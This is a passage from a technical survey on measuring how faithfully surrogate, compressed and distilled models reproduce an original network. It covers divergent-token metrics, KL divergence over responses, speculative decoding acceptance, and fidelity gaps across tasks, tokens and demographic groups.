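The user's question should determine the size of the neighborhood, not the surrogate's score. If the applicant could raise their income by at most $5,000, the test should cover changes up to $5,000. Choosing the size with the lowest error would favor tiny neighborhoods, where even a constant fits well. *OptiLIME* (2020) instead balances the surrogate's fit, which tends to worsen as the kernel widens, against the stability of its coefficients, which tends to improve. This is a sensible way to get repeatable explanations, but the resulting neighborhood may be unrelated to the changes that interest the user. *Regional Explanations* (2026) found that small changes in width could greatly change LIME's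 coefficients on German credit data, and there is no known correct explanation to tune the width against.

A neighborhood's width is easier to choose when it is translated into changes in the input. Koriche and colleagues use yes-or-no features and a setting σ that narrows the neighborhood as it increases, the opposite of LIME's. Each feature changes with probability e^(−σ)/(1 + e^(−σ)). With 20 features, an average of ten change at σ = 0 and 2.4 at σ = 2. A user can much more easily judge whether an applicant with ten altered features is still relevant than whether σ should be 0.

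If the question doesn't imply a size for the region, the researcher can report fidelity at several radii. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) argues against assuming one right level of locality, and treats a surrogate's coverage (how widely it applies) as a property to report alongside its fidelity and complexity. The test also needs enough points at each radius. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for example, uses 50,000 synthetic points within a stated radius. Fidelity at the explained input needs a separate check, because an average over thousands of neighbors can hide an error there.

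Perturbed inputs should be checked against known limits before they are used to fit or test a surrogate, but discarding impossible values may not be enough. If a person has no capital gain or loss, adding Gaussian noise and discarding negative values leaves only variations with both a gain and a loss, although most people in the census data have neither. A better sampler would leave most of those zeros unchanged, as resampling real records does.

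## Measuring fidelity over generated text

A language model creates most of its own inputs as it writes a response, so measuring fidelity over generated text requires choosing which model writes the test inputs.

### Teacher forcing and free generation

Teacher forcing gives both models the same fixed text as context, whereas in free generation each model continues from its own earlier tokens. Suppose the original model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra, an inland city", but the surrogate's top prediction for the sixth word is "Sydney". Teacher forcing records one changed prediction and then puts "Canberra" in the surrogate's context, so the models may agree on everything that follows. In free generation, the surrogate would continue from "Sydney" and describe a different city.

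Researchers accept this limitation mainly because teacher forcing is fast. It scores a whole text in one pass, while generation needs a pass for every token. *PRISM* (2026), which presents a method for comparing models, reports that scoring the reference answers to 256 school mathematics problems took 8.9 seconds, while generating new answers took 556.7 seconds. The generated answers were about twice as long, so generation took roughly 31 times as long per token.

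Small differences per token can add up to large differences between responses. If a surrogate picks the same token as the original 99% of the time, independently at each position, it reproduces a 200-token response exactly with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. For 1,000 tokens, the probability is about 0.004%.

The teacher-forced comparison in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, where 98.1% of top tokens matched, shows the same effect. Each of the 15 responses contained at least one changed prediction, so the compressed model would not have reproduced any of them in full. Teacher forcing removes each error from the context before it can affect later predictions, so the even spread of changes over the responses doesn't support the paper's conclusion that errors do not compound over longer texts.

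### The share of divergent tokens and the first divergent token

Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent Token Metrics*, proposed two measures for compressed models that are still useful. Both start the same way:

1. Give the original a prompt and let it write a response by greedy decoding, which always picks the top token.
2. Run the surrogate once over the prompt and that response.
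3. Mark every position in the response where the surrogate's top token differs from the token that the original wrote.

The share of divergent tokens is the number of marked positions divided by the length of the response. It measures how often someone would have to correct the surrogate to keep it on the original's text. Deiseroth and colleagues define the share as the count itself, despite the name. The first divergent token is the number of tokens that match before the first marked position.

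Suppose two surrogates each have two divergent tokens in a 200-token response, the first at positions 5 and 6 and the second at positions 180 and 190. The share of divergent tokens is 1% for both, but the first surrogate matches only 4 tokens before it diverges, while the second matches 179.

Under greedy decoding, the first divergent token is also where the two models' free-running texts start to differ, since their contexts are identical until then. Near-ties are a small exception, because scoring a text in one pass can round differently from generating it token by token. In *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a model with 100% teacher-forced accuracy on a text still failed to reproduce it for this reason.

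When a surrogate never diverges, Deiseroth and colleagues record the position of the first divergent token as the maximum length. The average position therefore depends on the length of the test responses, so a report should give that length and the share of responses that never diverged. If each token has an independent 1% chance of diverging, about half of long responses will have diverged by the 69th token.

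Their results for Llama 2 7B show that models with nearly equal perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, can differ in how closely they track the original. They stored 150 of the model's components in 8 bits, choosing the components in different ways. Two of the resulting models had perplexities of 5.490 and 5.489 and the same average benchmark score, but their outputs first diverged from the original model's after an average of 54 and 72 tokens, respectively.

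Two models can provably have almost equal perplexity on a text and yet differ at every token they write. The proof starts with a model whose top two tokens are nearly tied at every position, then slightly raises the probability of the second so that it becomes the first. Real models are confident at many positions, so this is a worst case.

A more practical bound uses the surrogate's average loss on the original's text to limit how many tokens can diverge. A token with a probability above 0.5 must be the top token, so the surrogate's loss is at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, wherever its top token differs from the one in the text. If its average loss is 0.02 nats per token, at most 0.02/0.69 = 2.9% of tokens can diverge.

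### How clustering changes the chance of an exact match

The 13% figure assumes that disagreements are independent and equally likely in every response. The average agreement rate can stay at 99% while the chance of an exact match changes a lot:

| How the disagreements fall in 200-token responses | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Independent, 1% at every position | 13% |
| In runs of four, each starting at 0.25% of positions | 61% |
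| Half of responses at 0.1% per token, half at 1.9% | 42% |
| 20 uncertain tokens per response at 10% each, the rest at 0% | 12% |

For a fixed total number of disagreements, more responses match exactly when the disagreements come in runs, because one disagreement is enough to spoil a match and the rest of the run makes no difference. More responses also match when most of the disagreements fall in the hard responses. Concentrating disagreements on a few uncertain tokens does not increase exact matches if every response has the same number of those tokens. If tokens disagree independently and the expected total is fixed, exact matches are most likely when every token has the same chance of disagreement.

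Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, use uncertain tokens to argue that long texts are less prone to error than the simple formula implies. They write about correctness, but the same reasoning applies to agreement. If a response has *k* key tokens with an error rate of *a* and *n − k* others with an error rate of *b*, the chance of no errors is (1 − a)^k × (1 − b)^(n − k). When *b* is close to 0 and *k* grows more slowly than *n*, a response can get much longer without becoming much less likely to match. They built this model from other researchers' results and did not measure *k*, *a* and *b* together on any test, so it can't yet be used to predict a match rate.

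The first divergent token reflects all of these patterns, so measuring it on the relevant prompts is better than calculating a match rate from average agreement.

### KL divergence over whole responses

KL divergence can also compare the two models' distributions over complete responses. A model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tokens before it. The log ratio of the two models' probabilities for the response is therefore the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Averaging over responses that the original writes gives the chain rule:

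KL over responses = sum over positions of the average per-token KL, with prefixes written by the original

Positions after the end of a response contribute 0 to the KL. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a KL of 10 nats. The original's response is then typically e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable under the original as under the surrogate. The surrogate's text may still be just as good, because even a slight difference in how strongly the two models prefer "big" over "large" adds to the total every time the choice comes up. Because the total grows with length, a report should give the average length and the KL per token alongside it.

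There are too many possible responses to compute the KL exactly, so researchers estimate it from samples. The simplest method draws responses from the original and averages the log ratio of the probabilities that the original and the surrogate assign to each one. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this estimate is noisy and can even be negative. They instead compute the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at every position of each sampled response, add up the results, and average over responses. They prove that this estimator has the same expected value as the simple one and never a higher variance.

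The earlier example of a confident original shows why. The original gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, while the surrogate gives them 0.60 and 0.40. The simple method records ln(0.99/0.60) = 0.50 if the original samples the first token and ln(0.01/0.40) = −3.69 if it samples the second. The exact method records 0.459 whichever token is sampled.

In *DivMerge*, Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues (2025) use a procedure that takes less compute. The reference model writes one greedy response per prompt, the second model scores it in a single pass, and they average the per-token divergence over the response and then over prompts. They note that sampling the responses would be more accurate. A single greedy response can miss divergence in other responses that the reference model would often write.

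The chain rule holds only for prefixes that the original samples. Other prefixes answer different questions:

| Who wrote the prefixes | What the sum of per-token KL measures |
|---|---|
| The original | Forward KL between the models' distributions over responses |
| People, in a fixed corpus | Divergence on that text, which neither model might write |
| The surrogate | Divergence in the contexts that the surrogate reaches by itself |

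If the surrogate generates the prefixes and we sum the reverse KL, KL(surrogate ‖ original), at each token, the sum averaged over sampled responses equals the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over whole responses. If we instead sum the forward KL on the same prefixes, the result is a useful diagnostic but not a KL between those two distributions.

### What happens on the surrogate's own text

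Excess accumulated error compares the last row of the table with the first. It is the percentage by which the total divergence on the surrogate's own prefixes exceeds the total on the original's prefixes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) introduced it for language models in general, and *DistillLens* (2026) applies it to distilled copies. If a surrogate accumulates 2 nats over 200 tokens of the original's text and 3 nats over 200 tokens of its own, the excess is 50%.

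*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) makes a similar comparison for distilled models that process images and text, using reference answers as the fixed text. The gap between the two totals widened as responses got longer.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, found a much more visible failure in heavily compressed models. They stored three Qwen3 models at averages of 2.79 and 1.88 bits per weight, then trained the six copies to match the originals' probabilities on fixed text. These are the averages for the six copies:

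| Task | Typical length of the original's response | Share of the original's score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions, scored without generation | – | 86% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 130 tokens | 56% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 130 tokens | 59% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 410 tokens | 27% |
| Harder competition mathematics (AMC23) | 3,200 tokens | 16% |

The tasks with longer responses are also harder, so length alone may not explain the decline. Results from the smallest model give better evidence. On 200 MATH-500 problems, 70% of the 2.79-bit copy's responses ended in repeated phrases, compared with 12% of the original's, and 95% reached the token limit, compared with 27%. The two models stopped at similar rates over the first few dozen tokens, but their rates diverged later.

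Chen and colleagues then trained the copy on its own responses, with another model's feedback at each token and a reward for correct answers. Repetition on MATH-500 fell to 17%, and accuracy rose from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the original's 27.2%. These gains support their view that the copy had lacked training on its own text. They don't show that the copy became more faithful, because for this one model the feedback came from a larger Qwen3 model rather than the original. On GSM8K, the copy ended up slightly more accurate than the original (43.1% compared with 41.6%).

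Errors don't always build up like this. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared how older language models continued real text and their own text. The models did somewhat worse on their own text, but the damage was limited and did not seem to grow during generation. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* concluded that errors do accumulate and that perplexity doesn't reveal it. Both studies judged models against human writing rather than against an original network. How much errors accumulate probably depends on how badly compression or distillation has damaged the surrogate, so it is worth measuring for each one.

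A low KL on the surrogate's own text can be misleading. Once the text starts repeating itself, both models may predict the next repetition with near certainty, so their distributions agree at almost every position of a useless response. Reporting the rate of repetition and the share of responses that reach the token limit is easy and helps detect this failure.

### Speculative decoding as a test of agreement

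Speculative decoding speeds up a language model and also tests how well a surrogate predicts it. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the original model checks them all in one pass. The original keeps the tokens before the first rejected one, replaces that token and discards the rest. The draft model then continues from there.

With greedy decoding, the original accepts a drafted token if it is also the original's top token. With sampling, the original accepts token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and the draft assign to x. The draft proposes x with probability q(x), so the overall chance of acceptance is the sum of min(p(x), q(x)) over all tokens, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance between p and q. In the example of the confident original, the chance of acceptance is 0.60 + 0.01 = 0.61, and the total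 variation distance is 0.39.

A perfect copy has an acceptance rate of 100% at any temperature, but its rate of matching the original's top token can be lower. If the original gives its top token a probability of 0.6, a perfect copy samples that token only 60% of the time. Meng (2026), in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, measured both rates for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and a 1.5-billion-parameter draft model from the same family. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered the top-token match rate from 91.7% to 83.6%, but the expected acceptance rate only from 92.7% to 91.5%.

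Acceptance varies by token. At words such as "wait" and "however", where the reasoning model reconsiders its work, the expected acceptance rate was 79% for Meng's same-family draft model and 44% for one from another family. At numbers and operators, it was at least 93% for both.

Felicio, whose study of changed predictions came up earlier, also tested whether teacher-forced measurements predict acceptance. The test covered 43 pairs of a draft and an original on school mathematics problems. In 23 pairs the draft was a compressed copy of the original, and in 20 it was a smaller model from the same family. Felicio then ran 12 drafts for two Qwen3 models in vLLM, a program for serving language models, on mathematics and coding problems. These are the average relative errors of the predictions:

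| What Felicio predicted | From total variation | From KL |
|---|---|---|
| Changed predictions, compressed copies | 4.3% | 9.3% |
| Changed predictions, smaller models | 3.6% | 12.5% |
| Greedy acceptance in vLLM | 1.1–2.4% | 2.5–22.3% |
| Sampled acceptance in vLLM | 1.2–7.7% | 3.1–22.7% |

The first two rows use a conversion from KL that Felicio fitted to the same kind of problem. When the conversion came from the original's wider set of texts, KL's errors rose to 17% and 44%. In the greedy vLLM tests, KL's errors were at most 5.1% on mathematics and at least 17.8% on code. KL did better than total variation for sampled acceptance on mathematics.

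In speculative decoding, acceptance per proposed token is lower than agreement per token, because a rejection discards every later token in the batch. If each token has an independent 90% chance of agreement and the draft model proposes five, the original model accepts 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 + 0.59 = 3.7 on average, or 74%. This calculation overestimated acceptance for all 43 of Felicio's pairs, by a little over 2 percentage points on average, because disagreements cluster. After a rejection, the next batch starts in the middle of a cluster, so its first tokens are likely to be rejected too. But clustering raises the chance that a whole response matches. When Felicio used the full sequence of agreements and disagreements instead of the average agreement rate, the relative error fell from 2.9% to 1.2% for compressed copies and 0.7% for smaller models.

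Acceptance alone is a poor guide to speed. Choosing the draft by total variation gave 85% to 100% of the best measured speedup, and choosing it by KL gave 93% to 100%. Both choices relied on estimating each draft's running time from its size, and this estimate was often wrong for compressed models.

Speculative decoding also shares the main limit of teacher forcing, since the original corrects every rejected token before the draft continues. Meng found that acceptance was slightly higher in the second half of long responses than in the first, after excluding responses that ran to the token limit. This shows that later positions aren't harder for those models to predict, but it doesn't show where a draft would end up without corrections. The excluded responses consisted mostly of the original repeatedly checking its own work, and acceptance on them was close to 99%, so including them would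 have made the drafts look better on long texts.

### What distillation does to the spread of responses

A surrogate can also differ from the original in how much its responses vary. Researchers often distill a language model by generating one response per prompt and training the surrogate on those responses. For a single prompt, the training loss is lowest when the surrogate assigns all its probability to that one response, even if the original would have generated many others.

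Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, compared how much responses to biomedical questions varied for GPT-2, the original, and for ten smaller copies. They converted each complete response to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the cosine similarity between the lists. The copies' responses varied noticeably less than the original's.

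Training on several responses per prompt helped somewhat. Cui and Pei report that the R-squared between the original's variability and the copies' rose from 0.071 with one response per prompt to 0.138 with five. A method that also weighted each model's responses by their consistency raised it to 0.152. Even then, the copies reproduced little of the pattern in the original's variability.

The narrowing did not appear in another test, where Cui and Pei gave 20 copies the same starting weights and training responses. These copies varied very slightly more than the original. Cui and Pei also found that small random changes to a copy's starting weights could make it noticeably less similar to the original, so one copy's score may not represent the distillation method. GPT-2 is a small and very old model, so the size of these effects could be quite different in current models. Similarity of meaning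 is also a coarse measure, since two responses can be close in meaning overall and still give opposite answers.

### Exact text, final answer or distribution of answers

These results suggest three standards for a faithful response. The strictest requires text identical to the original model's. A weaker one requires only the same final answer, whatever the wording or reasoning. The third requires the same distribution of answers over repeated samples.

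| What must match | Uses that need it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Stored outputs that must stay valid, tests for changes between versions | Greedy decoding, then the share of identical responses and the first divergent token |
| Final answer | Replacing the original on problems with one short answer | Free generation, then comparing extracted answers |
| Distribution of answers | Estimating how often the original refuses, makes an error or takes a risky action | Many samples per prompt from both models, then total variation over answers |

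Comparing single sampled answers can score a worse surrogate above a better one. Suppose the original answers a question with "12" in 60% of samples and "15" in the other 40%. A perfect copy's answer matches the original's with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. A surrogate that always answers "12" matches 60% of the time, although it never makes the original's mistake of answering "15". The total variation distance between the surrogate's and the original's answer distributions ranks the two correctly, at 0 for the perfect copy and 0.4 for the other.

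A surrogate can also fail the strictest standard but do well on weaker ones. The compressed model in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* diverged from all 15 of the original's responses. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, each answered three times, it was 93.8% accurate and the original was 94.1% accurate. Both averaged 2,051 tokens of reasoning. A 4-bit version was about as accurate, at 94.6%, but its reasoning was 59 tokens longer on average. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. Nor would a small sample, because the length of the original's reasoning varied by about 19% between runs on the same problem.

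Comparing the two models' response distributions requires many samples for each prompt. If the original gives an answer half the time, the frequency estimated from 100 responses has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so even a perfect copy will show some total variation distance from the original. Comparing two sets of responses from the original shows how much distance to expect from sampling alone.

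## Breaking fidelity down by task, token and group

A surrogate can match the original network closely on one kind of input and poorly on another, and an overall average hides the difference. Reporting fidelity separately for each slice shows it. A slice is a defined subset of inputs or token positions, such as questions about drug doses or closing brackets in computer code.

### How an average hides a slice

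Suppose a surrogate agrees with the original on 60% of a slice that makes up 1% of inputs, and on 99.5% of the rest. The overall agreement rate is 0.99 × 99.5% + 0.01 × 60% = 99.1%. Even if the surrogate disagreed with the original on every input in the slice, the overall rate would be 98.5%.

The slice matters much more when we count changed predictions. Across 100,000 inputs, 495 predictions change outside the slice and 400 inside it, so the slice, which is 1% of the inputs, accounts for 45% of the changes.

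The average does limit how low the agreement rate can be in a large slice. If a share *d* of all predictions changed, and the slice makes up a share *s* of all inputs, at most *d*/*s* of the predictions in the slice changed. If *d* is 0.9%, a slice with 10% of the inputs must have an agreement rate of at least 91%. For a slice with 1% of the inputs, the minimum falls to 10%, and for a slice smaller than *d*, the agreement rate could be zero.

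### Familiar and unfamiliar structures

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether simplified networks stay faithful on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Attention in the second layer did this matching.

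Attention compares a list of numbers from the current position, called a query, with a list from each earlier position, called a key. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

- Projection keeps only the few directions along which the queries and keys vary most.
- Clustering replaces each query and key with the nearest of a small number of typical ones.
- One-hot attention makes each position attend only to the earlier position with the highest score.

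They fitted the projection and the clusters to 1,000 training sequences. One-hot attention needs no fitting. They then compared each simplified network's predictions with the original's:

| Test sequences | Original's accuracy | Match after projection or clustering | Match after one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures with different bracket types | 100% | Close | Close |
| New structures | Nearly 100% | Worse | Close |
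| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Worse | Worse |

On familiar structures, a projection with only four of the original 32 dimensions gave the same prediction as the original network nearly 100% of the time. On new structures, the original was still almost always right, but the projected network often was not. The familiar sequences were also shorter, but the gap appeared even among short sequences with new structures, so length alone doesn't explain it. Someone who tested only familiar structures could wrongly conclude that four dimensions explain how the network matches brackets.

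The projection mainly lost detail about depth. It kept whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which narrows the search because the bracket to be closed is always at the same depth as the current position. Knowing odd or even was usually enough on familiar sequences. On harder ones, the simplified network often attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the projection to more varied sequences might help. But a projection keeps the directions with the most variation, so it can still drop an important feature that varies little.

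One-hot attention failed in the opposite direction, with slightly higher accuracy than the original on deeply nested sequences. The original sometimes made a mistake even when it gave the most attention to the right bracket, because it also attended to others, which one-hot attention ignores. A researcher who relied on this surrogate would overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting.

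Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with four-layer networks that predict the next character of Java functions. They projected one attention head (one of the attention units in a layer) at a time and counted how often the predictions matched the original's, using only characters that the original got right. Agreement was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the networks had never seen. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues about which bracket comes next. A change in the input that lowers fidelity on one task may not lower it on another.

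The gap between Java and the other languages also depended on what the network was predicting. It was small for spaces and Java keywords, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. Projecting one head lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unseen language. This head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it as its prediction. Copying requires attention to exactly the right place, whereas nearby characters are often enough to predict a space.

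These networks are tiny compared with current language models, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part at a time. The gaps may be much larger or smaller in a large model with many parts replaced.

### Why easy tokens dominate the average

Next-character accuracy was high in the Java experiment partly because so many characters are spaces or belong to keywords and repeated names. In ordinary text, punctuation, very common words and the endings of long words also fill many positions. The original model is often nearly certain about these tokens, so even a crude surrogate will match it there. An average over positions gives each of them as much weight as a more important token, such as a drug dose or the word "not".

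This can make the worse surrogate look better. Here are invented agreement rates for two surrogates on 10,000 tokens of medical text:

| Type of token | Positions | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation, common words and word endings | 7,000 | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Other words | 2,900 | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| Doses and negations | 100 | 95.0% | 60.0% |
| All tokens | 10,000 | 97.6% | 97.8% |

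Surrogate B has the higher average but changes 40% of the doses and negations. Averaging the three rates with equal weight gives 95.8% for A and 84.6% for B, which puts A ahead. But this average depends on how the researcher groups the tokens, so it can't replace the separate rates.

Average KL divergence has the same problem, because KL is close to 0 wherever both models are nearly certain of the same token. Adding predictable text to the test set therefore lowers the average even if the surrogate stays the same.

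It's hard to guess which tokens will be difficult for a surrogate. In Meng's test of speculative decoding, described earlier, the draft model did well on numbers and operators and worst on words such as "wait". Grouping positions by the original's confidence as well as by token type helps find weak spots that nobody anticipated.

### Class tokens and image patches

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and process each as a token. Many add a class token, which collects information about the whole image. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tested how a surrogate's effect depends on which tokens it handles. They used two versions of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing the class token's final output with a text description of each class.

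They trained cross-layer transcoders to stand in for all 12 multi-layer perceptrons and let errors pass from layer to layer. These are the accuracies with one of their transcoder designs:

| Images and patch size | Original | Class token replaced | Patch tokens replaced | All tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 32 pixels | 61.7% | 61.7% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| ImageNet-100, 32 pixels | 80.4% | 80.9% | 68.7% | 68.9% |
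| ImageNet-100, 16 pixels | 84.3% | 84.0% | 81.4% | 80.9% |

Using the transcoders only for the class token hardly affected accuracy, while using them for the patches lowered it by up to 12 percentage points. Most of this loss came from the earlier layers. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced only the last two perceptrons, accuracy stayed within half a point of the original model's in all three cases, even when the transcoders were used for every token.

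Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that the class token tolerates replacement because it draws on many layers, so an error in one layer matters less. It may also tolerate replacement simply because the other tokens are left almost untouched. With 32-pixel patches, an image has 49 patch tokens and one class token, and attention keeps passing information from the patch tokens to the class token even when only the class token's computation is replaced. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

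The imbalance also affects scores for reconstructing activations. For ImageNet-100 with 32-pixel patches, the transcoders' R-squared averaged 0.90 over all tokens and layers. Since 98% of the tokens are patches, this average would barely change even if the class token's reconstruction were very poor.

The accuracies of 80.4% and 80.9% also don't determine the agreement rate, which could be anywhere from 61% to nearly 100% under the bounds given earlier.

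### Surrogate fidelity for different groups of people

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured whether surrogates copy a model equally well for different groups of people. For each of four datasets, they trained a neural network and a logistic regression, then fitted several kinds of surrogate to each model's predictions. They compared agreement rates between groups, using people held out from training. None of the models or surrogates received the group labels.

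They calculated two gaps. The worst-group shortfall, as we might call it, is the overall agreement rate minus the rate for the group with the lowest fidelity. The mean gap is the average difference between pairs of groups. These are the results for the neural networks, in percentage points:

| Prediction and groups | LIME: shortfall | LIME: mean gap | Tree: shortfall | Tree: mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
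| High income, by sex | 6.9 | 20.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race (five groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending, by race (two groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The larger group can have the lower fidelity. With two groups, the shortfall equals the mean gap multiplied by the share of the population in the group with higher fidelity. For LIME on the income data, that share is 6.9/20.6, or about a third, so the surrogates were less faithful for the other two thirds, who in this dataset are men.

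The gaps were much smaller when the original was a logistic regression, at most 2.4 points for LIME. LIME's surrogates are linear, so they can copy a nearly linear model well for every group. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), which covers six explanation methods, likewise reports that group differences are more likely when the original is complex and non-linear. For language models, *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) reports gender differences in the faithfulness of explanations even when the models' training data was unbiased.

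When Balagopalan and colleagues gave extra weight to examples that LIME's surrogates initially got wrong, the gaps narrowed on three of the four datasets. Training surrogate trees on equal numbers of people from each group did not reliably narrow the gaps.

Group differences matter especially when someone uses a surrogate to check whether the original treats groups alike. Suppose the original approves 50% of loan applicants in group A and 40% in group B, while the surrogate approves 50% and 48%. The gap between groups is 10 points in the original but only 2 in the surrogate. A signed error is the surrogate's output minus the original's, so it averages 0 in group A and +8 points in group B. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the difference between these two averages always equals the error in the gap, which here is 8 points.

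A surrogate can misstate the approval rate of the group where its agreement rate is higher. In group A, it might wrongly approve 10% of applicants and wrongly reject another 10%. Its agreement rate is then 80%, but the errors cancel, so its approval rate matches the original model's. In group B, it might wrongly approve 8% and wrongly reject nobody. Its agreement rate is then 92%, but its approval rate is 8 percentage points too high. A fairness audit therefore needs both the agreement rate and the average signed error for each group.

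### Compression damage for different groups

Most studies of compression and demographic groups measure each group's errors against the truth, not agreement with the original.

*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar, 2026) removed layers from the audio part of a speech recognition system and tested it on 26,417 recordings. The test used the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

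| Layers removed (of 32) | All speakers | Black speakers | Asian speakers | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% | 24.5 | 1.9 |

Removing two layers slightly lowered the average error rate but raised the rate for Black speakers by 0.9 points. No other group had a statistically significant rise. The rate for Native American speakers fell by 2.5 points, which is good for those speakers but still a departure from the original model.

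Removing eight layers nearly doubled the gap in error rate between Black and Asian speakers but left the ratio almost the same, because both groups' error rates nearly doubled. Reporting only the gap or only the ratio would be misleading. Kolluri and colleagues retrained the connector between the audio layers and the language model after each cut, but only once per setting, so some of the smaller changes may come from retraining.

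*Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) reports that pruning widened demographic gaps in speech recognition, distillation mostly narrowed gaps between accents, and quantization fell in between. In a large Whisper model, removing half the weights more than doubled the gap between Black and Asian speakers, while storing the weights in 4 bits had a much smaller effect.

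An older image experiment is often cited as evidence that compression hurts rare groups most. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 0.85% of the training photographs showed blond men, while 14% showed blond women. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The share of non-blond men labeled blond rose by 50%, compared with 6% for non-blond women.

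Those are relative increases from very low rates. In absolute terms, the error rose from 0.93% to about 1.4% for men and from 4.1% to 4.4% for women. The opposite error, missing blond hair, rose more for women, from 19% to 27%, than for men, from 63% to 68%. So pruning increased one type of error more for men, the rarer group, and the other more for women, although the networks already missed most blond men before pruning.

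*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) comes closer to measuring fidelity in language models, because it pairs each response from an original model with the response from its quantized copy. The study compared 10 models with 50 quantized copies on 13 tests of social bias. On two tests, 13% to 14% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. The figure was 21% on a third test, but there another model judged the responses and may have overcounted changes. Responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change when the original was uncertain as when it was confident.

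Pooling results across models can hide changes, just as pooling across groups can. Across all the copies, the share of biased responses rose by 1.6% for questions about men and fell by 1.1% for questions about short people. For copies of one 14-billion-parameter model, it rose by 7% for men and fell by 10.3% for short people. The most extreme results were a rise of 18.6% for men and a fall of 14.1% for short people, in copies of two different models. Hua and colleagues tested many combinations of model and group, and the most extreme of many noisy results tend to overstate the true differences.

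*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar cancellation. Reducing one model's weights to 3 bits each raised its preference for stereotyped answers by about 6 points on sentences about men and lowered it by about 4 on sentences about women, so the overall score barely moved.

Wu and colleagues also found that compressed models kept a larger share of their accuracy on questions about obscure facts than on questions about famous ones. With one type of pruning, the share kept for obscure facts was 23 to 40 points above the overall figure. These accuracy scores don't prove that the models preserved their answers about obscure facts more faithfully, and the pattern was less consistent on a second dataset. Still, the result is a good reason to measure rare slices instead of assuming that they are the worst.

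### Choosing and sampling slices

The researcher should choose the slices based on how the surrogate will be used, and write them down before seeing any results. For a surrogate that will help doctors understand a diagnostic network, the slices might include each serious disease, patients with several conditions, each age group and each hospital's equipment. The definitions should depend on the input or the original network's output, because selecting inputs by the surrogate's output can leave out the cases it missed. The fraud surrogate, for example, failed to flag most of the transactions that the network flagged.

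It also helps to choose the measures and a minimum sample size in advance. Before their analysis, Kolluri and colleagues chose the worst group's error rate as their main measure, and they analyzed only groups with at least 200 recordings and 30 minutes of audio. *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, flags groups that are too small instead of testing them, and estimates the smallest difference the available data could detect. Finding no difference in a small group is weak evidence that none exists.

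Rare slices need deliberate sampling. A random sample of 2,000 inputs would include only about 20 from a slice with a 1% share. A researcher could instead draw 500 inputs from the slice and 1,500 from the rest. With the agreement rates from the start of this section, the models would match on about 300 and 1,493 of these, or 89.6% overall. This understates the true agreement rate because the slice makes up 25% of the sample but only 1% of all inputs. Weighting each part by its real share gives 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 99.5% = 99.1%, as before.

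The report should give the worst slice's fidelity next to the average, with the number of inputs used to measure each. But the worst of many small slices will look bad partly by chance. If a surrogate's true agreement rate is 95% on each of 20 slices, and the researcher tests 50 inputs from each, there is a 54% chance that at least one slice will have a measured rate of 88% or lower.

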